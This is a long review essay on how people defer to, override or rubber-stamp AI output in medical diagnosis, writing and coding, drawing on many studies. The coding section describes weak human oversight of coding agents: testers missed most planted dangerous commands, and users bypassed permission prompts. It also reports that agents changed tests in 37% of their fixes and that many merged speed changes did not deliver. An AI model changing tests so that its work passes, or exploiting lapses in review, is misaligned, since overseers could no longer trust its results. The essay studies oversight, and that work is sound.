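A doctor who is misled once might learn from seeing how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The task was treatment rather than diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient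 recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
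| Judged effectiveness, "barely sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label, but from only three of those with the favourable one. Going untreated lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false classification led to about five fewer recoveries per physician in the first group.

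Following the label also limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that patients recovered just as often without the drug. But they left about 19 of the other 30 patients untreated and treated 11, which gave them a much better comparison. They still rated the useless drug 47 out of 100 for these patients, so a lack of data cannot fully explain their mistake.

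The physicians might have overrated the treatment even without the AI's label, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the label's influence. Vinas and colleagues did not test labels from another source, so the same label from a human expert might have influenced the physicians just as much. The researchers also accept that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the AI was unproven.

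### An AI that gets worse during the session

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in November 2026, examined whether doctors notice when an AI fails. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. One group saw the AI's recommendation first, and the other saw it only after forming an opinion. Neely (2026) gives the main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The 48 physicians, who were classifying heart sounds, were right about 81% of the time at first and about 58% at the end. Only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

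Neely concludes that human review is not a safeguard if the reviewer cannot see the error. The results support his point about noticing the AI's failure, but they do not show doctors following the AI blindly. The AI was wrong in every case in the final block (0% reliability), so every correct answer required overriding it. Physicians answered correctly in more than half of those cases, even though the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

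The physicians had the opposite problem in the first block. If the AI was right in 90% of those cases, they would have scored about nine points higher by copying it, so their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones. The same physicians therefore overrode the AI too often when it was good and too rarely when it was useless, as one would expect if they could not tell how good it was.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer at once. This is surprising, because people with their own opinion should be better able to resist an AI that is always wrong. The trial was small, and 38% of the participants were still in training, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that this safeguard lowers accuracy.

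### Good advice that doctors reject

Experiments that give doctors wrong advice can reveal deference, but they reveal little about how often doctors reject correct advice. Economists studied both problems in an experiment with professional radiologists recruited through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays, with either an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical background, both, or neither. The economists compared their judgements with those of an ideal reader who gives each piece of information the weight it deserves. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, much as the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues did.

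Giving an AI's advice too little weight leads people to override it when it is right. Such overrides also accounted for most of the points lost by the four clinical teams that Campagner and colleagues found scoring below a stronger AI.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to count such losses. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors at a hospital in Seoul classified 100 images of eardrums as showing chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later they classified the same images with the AI's predictions on screen. The last two columns cover images on which the AI's prediction differed from the doctor's earlier diagnosis.

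| Doctors | Human-alone score | AI-alone score | Team score | Accepted the AI's answer | Right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 66% | 42% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 95.0% | 93.8% | 84% | 47% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 95.0% | 86.6% | 80% | 17% |

Every group of doctors became much more accurate with the AI's help but still scored below the AI alone. The doctors made 1,300 assessments with the AI and got 1,171 right, 64 fewer than the AI did. They rejected its answer 104 times when it differed from their earlier diagnosis, and only 33 of those rejections led to a correct diagnosis. Even the professors were wrong most of the times they rejected its answer. With the AI's help, they were less accurate than the senior residents, who had been well behind them without it but accepted more of its answers.

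Disagreement with the AI explains only part of the shortfall. In another 33 assessments, the doctor had originally agreed with the AI's correct answer but gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency between readings, but they are still bad overrides because the correct prediction was on the screen.

The size of the improvement is less certain. All the doctors worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from remembering the images. The answer key also covered only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed difficult cases and made the AI look better than it would in a clinic.

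Training appears to reduce deference to wrong advice elsewhere too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Wrong answers were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still had some effect.

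In clinics, doctors may not use the AI at all. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports on a large trial in British primary care in which introducing an AI stethoscope did not significantly increase diagnoses of heart failure, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a test for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to distinguish clinical notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway.

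Doctors in clinics could also get into the habit of approving the AI's answers. Unlike the participants in these experiments, whom nobody could sue, the doctors Bettelheim describes have legal reasons to avoid disagreeing with an AI.

### A successful trial without an AI-only arm

The strongest evidence that AI can improve diagnosis in practice comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest.

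Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

The trial therefore measured uplift, which is the comparison that matters to a health service choosing between the two ways of screening. It cannot show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms assessed by the AI alone. The published detection rates are consistent with the radiologists having either improved or worsened the AI's results. If the AI alone, set to cause the same number of false alarms, would have detected 76% of cancers, then the radiologists added 4.5 percentage points. If it would have detected 85%, then they lowered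 detection by 4.5 points by dismissing cancers that it had flagged.

Researchers could narrow the gap by running the AI alone on the stored images, without denying any woman a radiologist's reading. They would have to choose how suspicious an image must be for the AI to recall the woman, since a lower threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. A harder problem is that only women the radiologists recalled had follow-up tests. If the AI flagged a woman they had cleared, nobody would know whether she had cancer unless it appeared later. Counting all such cases as false alarms would make the AI look worse than it was and the radiologists' contribution look larger.

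### Sorting the studies

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to near-total deference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, so the AI alone scored 70%. The last column of the table gives estimates of each group's score on those 40 mammograms, based on the first two columns.

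| Readers | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong | Estimated team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The less experienced readers resisted few of the wrong suggestions, but they also made bad overrides, giving a wrong answer about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was correct. By this estimate, they would have gained eight points by copying every suggestion, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The same people can therefore accept bad advice and reject good advice, so a study that measures only one of these errors is incomplete.

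With that caution, the studies sort as follows.

| Pattern | Study | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total deference, but only to wrong advice | Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced readers | Right on 20% to 25% of cases with a wrong suggestion |
| Partial deference | Qazi and colleagues | About a third of the loss that full delegation could have caused |
| Partial deference | Jabbour and colleagues | Less accurate with a biased AI than without AI |
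| Partial deference | Vinas and colleagues | Followed a false label, but still treated many patients against it |
| Partial deference | Heart-sound trial, last block | 58% right with an AI that was always wrong |
| Harmful overriding | Heart-sound trial, first block | 81% right with an AI that was right 90% of the time |
| Harmful overriding | Yi and colleagues | 64 fewer correct answers than the AI |
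| Under-use | Goh and colleagues | Median of 76% with an AI that scored 92% alone |
| Undetermined | Everett and colleagues | Team and AI scores too imprecise to separate |
| Undetermined | Gommers and colleagues | No AI-alone score |

The chest X-ray experiment is a case of harmful overriding to the extent that neglecting the AI changed the radiologists' final decisions.

None of these studies shows a complete rubber-stamp equilibrium. The senior residents in Seoul came closest. They accepted 84% of the AI answers that differed from their own and scored 1.2 points below the AI. The doctors in that study spent a median of three seconds per image. But they had only one session with the AI, and most of the other experiments were similarly short. Only records from long-term use can show whether doctors who use a strong AI every day come to accept nearly all of its answers.

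## Evidence from writing

A press release, unlike a diagnosis, can't be checked against an answer key. Two very different versions may both be good, and one round of editing may improve the opening and spoil the ending. Researchers therefore can't sort every change to an AI's draft into good and bad overrides, the way Campagner and colleagues did with diagnoses. Instead, researchers have to look for the person's contribution in the edits, the person's requests to the AI, and the grades.

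One measure of deference in writing is *retention*, the share of the final text that matches the AI's output. Someone who submits a draft untouched has a retention of 100%, but may still have contributed, for example by putting facts in the prompt that the AI could not have known or by rejecting nine drafts before accepting the tenth. Low retention doesn't prove that the writer contributed, because rewording a good draft may not improve it.

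Only grades can show whether the person improved the text. Graders have to mark the AI's own draft alongside the joint text without knowing which is which, and the difference in grades is the gain over AI alone. This gain includes everything the person added if the AI wrote its draft from the bare assignment, but only the person's editing if the AI worked from their detailed prompt, because that draft already contains some of their contribution.

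### When graders also marked the AI's own text

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it for the second. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

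People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The group with access took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. These figures probably understate the effect on people who used ChatGPT, because a fifth of the group with access chose not to use it.

Participants made few changes to the text ChatGPT gave them. In the group with access, 33% reported submitting its first output unedited and 53% reported editing it. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper had put the unedited share at 68%, but the published version replaced that figure. The researchers also saved a copy of each participant's text every minute, which is better evidence than these self-reports. People who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most were active for two minutes or less. Much of the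 editing was filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

People who spent longer on this editing did not get better grades, and participants who used ChatGPT scored about the same on average as raw ChatGPT output. Because the tasks were short and self-contained, participants could add little through their prompts, so the comparison covers nearly everything they might have contributed.

The grades also suggest deference. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among those with access to it. If everyone with access had submitted the AI's text, their own writing ability would not have affected their second grade, and the correlation would have been about zero. The correlation could also be smaller because ChatGPT helped weak writers catch up while strong writers kept doing their own work, but the short editing times make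 that less likely.

Participants who could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 also produced texts no better than ChatGPT's own, according to the working paper. In the "cognitive surrender" experiments, by contrast, people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and told their results. Those people had errors to find in the puzzles, but someone looking at a competent press release may not know what to improve.

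Within a single session, this comes close to a rubber-stamp equilibrium. Participants saved time by submitting the AI's text, and those who worked on it longer did not get higher grades. But the study could have missed a small improvement, since the graders agreed only modestly (two grades of the same text had a correlation of 0.44). The tasks also suited ChatGPT, because they called for generic, persuasive prose and did not require accurate facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful there, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. In those jobs, a person who writes less well than the AI could still improve its text by adding what it lacks.

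A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated advertisements and other persuasive texts written by experts, by ChatGPT, or by both together. Either the expert or ChatGPT had the final say on each joint text. Readers were most satisfied with the texts ChatGPT wrote alone, followed closely by the joint texts on which it had the final say. Joint texts on which the expert had the final say were about as satisfying as those the expert wrote alone.

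ChatGPT therefore barely helped these experts, and they would have pleased readers more by leaving its text unchanged. They resemble the doctors who overrode a stronger AI, whereas Noy and Zhang's participants matched the AI by barely editing its text. Both results are consistent with the 2024 review, in which the average gain on creation tasks was indistinguishable from zero. Reader satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of an advertisement's quality, since an expert who cuts an appealing claim that the company can't defend may lower the rating but still help the client.

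### Ghostwriter or sounding board

People can also write with an AI without asking it for a draft. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertisements with and without a language model. Some used the model as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text, while others used it as a "sounding board" that commented on what they had written themselves. The researchers ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks, so the measure of quality did not depend on a grader's taste.

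The sounding board helped non-experts, whose advertisements also became more like the experts' in content. The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and concluded that the ghostwriter's draft anchored people, who stayed too close to the version they saw first.

Keeping more of the AI's text seems to have been a mistake for the experts. They did better alone than with a ghostwriter, so the model's drafts were probably weaker than what they would have written. However, these comparisons are with people who wrote unaided, not with advertisements written by the model alone, so it is unknown what the human added to the AI.

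Deferring can also do harm when the AI is usually the better partner. In a field experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it produced much better work than those who did not. The researchers chose another task, a business problem with a correct solution, because it was beyond the model's abilities. Consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than consultants without it. The uplift was negative, as it was for the clinicians to whom Jabbour and colleagues gave a biased model.

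Experiments that compare several ways of working with an AI often leave out the AI working alone. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to one of four versions of an AI assistant or to a control group without support, and experts from the car industry rated their ideas. This design can show which version works best for people, but not how much people add to what the AI would produce alone.

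### Choosing among the AI's ideas

A person who picks the best two of an AI's 20 ideas may contribute a lot to a text, even if the AI wrote every word of it. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether it matters that the AI's ideas arrive before people make this choice.

Researchers asked 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 for a final review. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules of access to DeepSeek V3.2, a much newer model than the one Noy and Zhang used. One schedule included a warning after every response not to rely too much on the AI. Four experienced raters, who did not know which schedule each team had, scored each proposal for creativity, mostly on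 a scale from 1 to 7.

| Access to the AI | Ideas written down before selection | Proposals submitted | Retention | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.1 | – | 4.39 |
| During the search | 19.8 | 2.9 | 65% | 4.88 |
| During the search, with warnings | 13.6 | 2.2 | 47% | 4.71 |
| During selection | 3.8 | 3.6 | 82% | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 93% | 4.87 |

Teams that had the AI during the search scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it for the same length of time during selection. The second group did not clearly outscore teams without AI.

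Huang, Yu and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each idea's quality is a random draw and the team keeps the best ones. The ideas kept from a larger pool are then better on average. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best two of four ideas average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. The researchers estimate that one standard deviation of idea quality corresponds to about 0.47 points, so the larger pool should add 0.46 points. The teams with early access scored 0.49 points higher than those without AI.

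Teams that first got the AI after they had begun selecting ideas spent 29% of their queries asking for new ones, compared with 11% for teams that had the AI from the start. They also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, apparently because they added new ideas without comparing them with the old ones.

The close match between 0.46 and 0.49 does not show that people chose well. The calculation assumes that teams always picked the best ideas and that the AI's ideas were no better than their own. If the AI's ideas were better on average, a team could have gained by picking among them at random. There is little direct evidence of skilled selection, since proposals from before the selection stage were rated no higher than later ones. The AI's instructions also changed, from supplying as many ideas as possible during the search to helping refine and screen them during selection.

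The experiment had no AI-only arm, so the human's added value is again unknown. In such an arm, DeepSeek could have generated 20 ideas, chosen two and written them up without the students.

The amount of AI text that teams kept shows how much they deferred to the AI, but it is a poor guide to quality. Teams that had the AI throughout kept far more of its text than teams that had it only during the search, yet their scores were nearly the same. The warnings reduced retention from 65% to 47% without a clear change in creativity. Among teams on the same schedule, those with more AI text tended to score higher, but the teams chose how much to use, so the AI text may not have caused the higher scores.

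Measured retention also depends heavily on how researchers match sentences. In the table, a sentence counts as the AI's if it closely resembles anything the AI gave the team. Huang, Yu and colleagues also tried assigning each sentence to whichever source it most resembled, out of the AI's output, the team's chat and the members' drafts. By that rule the AI's share for teams with early access was only 13%, presumably because a sentence someone copied from the AI into a draft could count as the team's own. Retention figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same matching rules.

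The results also depended on the grader. Scores from ten language models on the same proposals matched the human ratings in showing that access to AI helped, but showed no difference between early and late access. Using only AI graders would have missed the main result of the experiment.

### Passing on text without reading it

In this experiment, only the team member who asked the AI a question could see its answer, and some of the AI's text reached the submission without the rest of the team discussing it. Among teams that had the AI during selection, 9.6% of its suggestions entered the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% among teams that had it during the search.

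Office workers make a similar complaint. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees an open-ended question about good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 630 (63.6%) said the sender should at least read and check the text before sending it. Another 187 responses were complaints that senders saved themselves effort by leaving the checking, cutting or repair to the recipient. Fourteen people objected to colleagues who sent unchecked text with a note asking the recipient to verify it.

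These senders have little incentive to check what they send, like the reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss from an error. But respondents said they lost trust in colleagues who passed on unchecked text. This gives senders a reason to read the text first, if recipients can tell when it has not been checked.

The survey cannot show how common the practice is. The 63.6% is the share of people who volunteered a standard, not the share of texts that fell short of it. Someone who complained may have received one unread document or one every day. Recipients also could not see whether the sender had read the text, so many of them judged by stock phrases and formatting. They would mistake a carefully checked text with those features for a neglected one, and might not notice that nobody had read a polished one. The respondents all worked for one technology company, and people with strong views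 may have been more likely to answer.

Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work, and estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. The survey comes closer to measuring frequency, but it too relies on recipients' impressions. To learn how often staff forward unread text, an employer would need records like Noy and Zhang's minute-by-minute copies, which show how long people worked on a text after pasting it in and what they changed.

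## Evidence from coding

A programmer who works with an AI may rubber-stamp one part of the work and take great care over another. *Coding agents*, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves, leave three parts of the work to people: choosing and specifying the task, approving individual steps such as running a command, and reviewing the finished code. Someone who approves every command may still rewrite the plan or reject the result.

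Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a step but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rejected plan is not necessarily a bad one, since the user may have changed their mind about what they wanted, but users who reject this many plans are evidently reading them.

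### Approving the agent's steps

A 97% approval rate would be about right if nearly all requests were safe, and Anthropic thinks most are. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%, so researchers have to count how many dangerous requests people stop.

Anthropic ran a *planted-error test*, which deliberately inserts wrong AI outputs to measure how many of them people catch. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands planted early in a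 session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The human check would have added about half a percentage point, before counting any safe commands that people would have blocked by mistake.

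The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. However, its usage figures suggest that many real users don't want to check each step either. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed.

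In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Most steps in these sessions don't need a person's approval, so people no longer rubber-stamp them. The agent returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

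### Merging the finished code

Developers usually propose a change to shared code through a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Maintainers reject pull requests far more often than users reject permission requests. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 9,799 pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Maintainers merged 63% of them overall, with rates ranging from 54% for the agent Devin to 71% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The ranking of agents depends on the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's pull requests were more likely to be merged than Cursor's, but in Peralta and colleagues' sample, Claude Code's merge rate was ten percentage points lower than Cursor's.

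Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. Counting every rejection as an override would therefore exaggerate how much reviewers correct the AI.

Merge rates are just as hard to interpret, because they count a pull request as the agent's success even when a reviewer asked for revisions or changed the code. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79% showed no sign of either. In 15%, reviewers had done one or the other, often to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions.

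*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The paper's comparison with human-written code in the same projects makes this look less like neglect. The last two rows below combine the paper's counts of who took part.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
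| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With at least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| With human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written code about equally often. But on agent-written code they usually worked alongside an AI reviewer, and about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written code. These records measure oversight imperfectly, because the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code carefully without commenting, and a reviewer who typed only "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as having taken part.

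When people do review AI-written code, they don't necessarily rush. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, tracked open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% on the others, some of which probably contained AI-written code too. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before but spread their attention over much more code.

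Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests from ordinary contributors without detected AI use, and this share hardly changed. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter through automation, the share fell below 30%.

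Some staff at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account, but AI reportedly writes at least 75% of new code at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Do reviewers find the defects?

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. The share who would block approval while still uncertain was 19.4% for human-written pull requests and 43.9% for AI-written ones.

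Experiments give less consistent results. In one by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as human or AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students in a laboratory. Those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and repaired the code better. Knowing that an AI wrote the code may make people more careful, but it doesn't reliably stop them from accepting errors.

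*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent-written changes meant to make software faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover, although a change meant only to improve speed should leave behaviour the same.

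Qi and colleagues also managed to run 23 rejected changes, and the claimed improvement held up in only six. Maintainers may therefore have screened out some of the worst changes, but the success rates of accepted and rejected changes are not directly comparable because the two groups were chosen and tested differently. Decisions seemed to depend more on the agent's reputation than on the change itself. Maintainers accepted 31% to 37% of changes from agents with little or no record of success in the project, and 70% from agents with a good record. Trusting an agent with a good record is sensible on average, but it does not help a maintainer find that agent's faulty changes.

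None of this evidence gives a detection rate for finished code, because nobody knows how many faulty changes the maintainers saw. Anthropic's 13.6% is a true detection rate, but it is for dangerous commands. The rate for whole pull requests could be higher, because reviewers have more time and context, or lower, because they have more code in which to miss something.

High acceptance may also be deserved. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked whether developers reversed 26,283 merged pull requests within 90 days. Developers reversed Codex's pull requests at about half the rate of human-written ones and Devin's at about 1.3 times that rate, while the rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Maintainers who merge agents' code as readily as their colleagues' may therefore be judging it about right. But developers reverse only changes that they notice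 causing trouble, so a change meant to improve speed could stay in the code indefinitely even if it has no effect.

### How tests take over the checking

Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can catch an error before anyone reads the code, and repeating them after every change takes almost no human time.

Good tests also make it more tempting to approve changes without checking them. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty and the tests catch 16 of them. The reviewer then sees 84 changes, of which four are faulty, so approving them all would be right 95% of the time. The reviewer must read more code to find each remaining fault, as happens whenever the AI's error rate falls. Those faults may also be the hardest to find, since the tests missed them.

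An agent that misunderstands the task may write faulty code and a test that expects the faulty result, so a passing test is weaker evidence when the same agent wrote both. In Qi and colleagues' sample, agents changed the tests in 37% of their fixes. Many developers seem aware of the problem. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents trusted test coverage less for AI-written code than for human-written code, and more of them counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval (55.2% compared with 28.5%).

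As tests improve, the person may contribute most by deciding what to test. A reviewer who notices that no test covers an empty file or a lost connection can prevent errors in all later versions without reading each version.

### A benchmark where deferring fails

*CentaurEval* tested people, AI agents and human-AI teams on programming tasks that agents cannot complete alone. Its 45 task templates start with ordinary algorithms and add complications such as vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. A template was kept only if a baseline AI solved at most one in 20 versions of it and several other leading models each solved at most one in ten. The tasks also include tedious work and unfamiliar programming tools, so that doing everything by hand is a poor strategy.

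The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted four tasks, two with GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) and two without, and had up to an hour per task. A solution had to pass hidden tests of both correctness and efficiency. The AI-alone score comes from Claude Sonnet 4, running in Copilot on 450 tasks made from the same templates.

| Difficulty | Human-alone score | AI-alone score | Team score |
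|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| All | 18.89% | 0.67% | 31.11% |

The teams achieved complementarity, scoring higher than either people or the AI alone. People solved 17 of 90 tasks (19%) unaided and 28 of 90 (31%) with the AI, an uplift of 12 percentage points. The AI alone solved three of 450 (0.7%), 30 points below the teams. The uplift was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but its size is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the team score runs from 22.5% to 41.3%.

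Rubber-stamping could not take hold here because someone who submitted whatever the agent produced could expect to pass less than 1% of the time, far below the 19% they could manage unaided. Each task also came with some visible tests, so participants could see many of the failures. The experiment fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, where teams tended to outperform both the human and the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two.

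Although the AI almost never finished a task alone, it still contributed a great deal. In a questionnaire, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed. It could suggest a useful idea to someone able to recognise it and carry it through.

The AI alone scored near zero largely because of how the researchers chose the tasks. If they had picked tasks at random from a software company's backlog, the AI would presumably have solved more of them, and the team's gain over the AI alone would have been smaller. The benchmark shows that collaboration can succeed on tasks the AI fails alone, but it doesn't measure how common those tasks are.

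The researchers call the need for collaboration "model-relative", because it can disappear when the model improves. They tested models that Copilot's agent mode offered on 26 July 2025, but not OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5. If a newer agent solved 40% of these tasks alone, a team that still scored 31% would do worse than the agent. A better agent would probably raise the team's score too, but that score might not stay above the agent's.

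In chess, human-computer teams were stronger than computers alone from 2005 to 2007 but have had no advantage since 2017, according to the essay *Cyborg evals*.

### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, nine months after the *CentaurEval* tests, one engineer supervised AI agents as they translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the move to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the finished change added just over a million. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He is not a neutral observer, since he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

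No one could have read all that code in 11 days. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece, with instructions to assume it was wrong. The standard for whether the program worked was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it worked for the new version too. Sumner merged the code once it passed every test on all six platforms.

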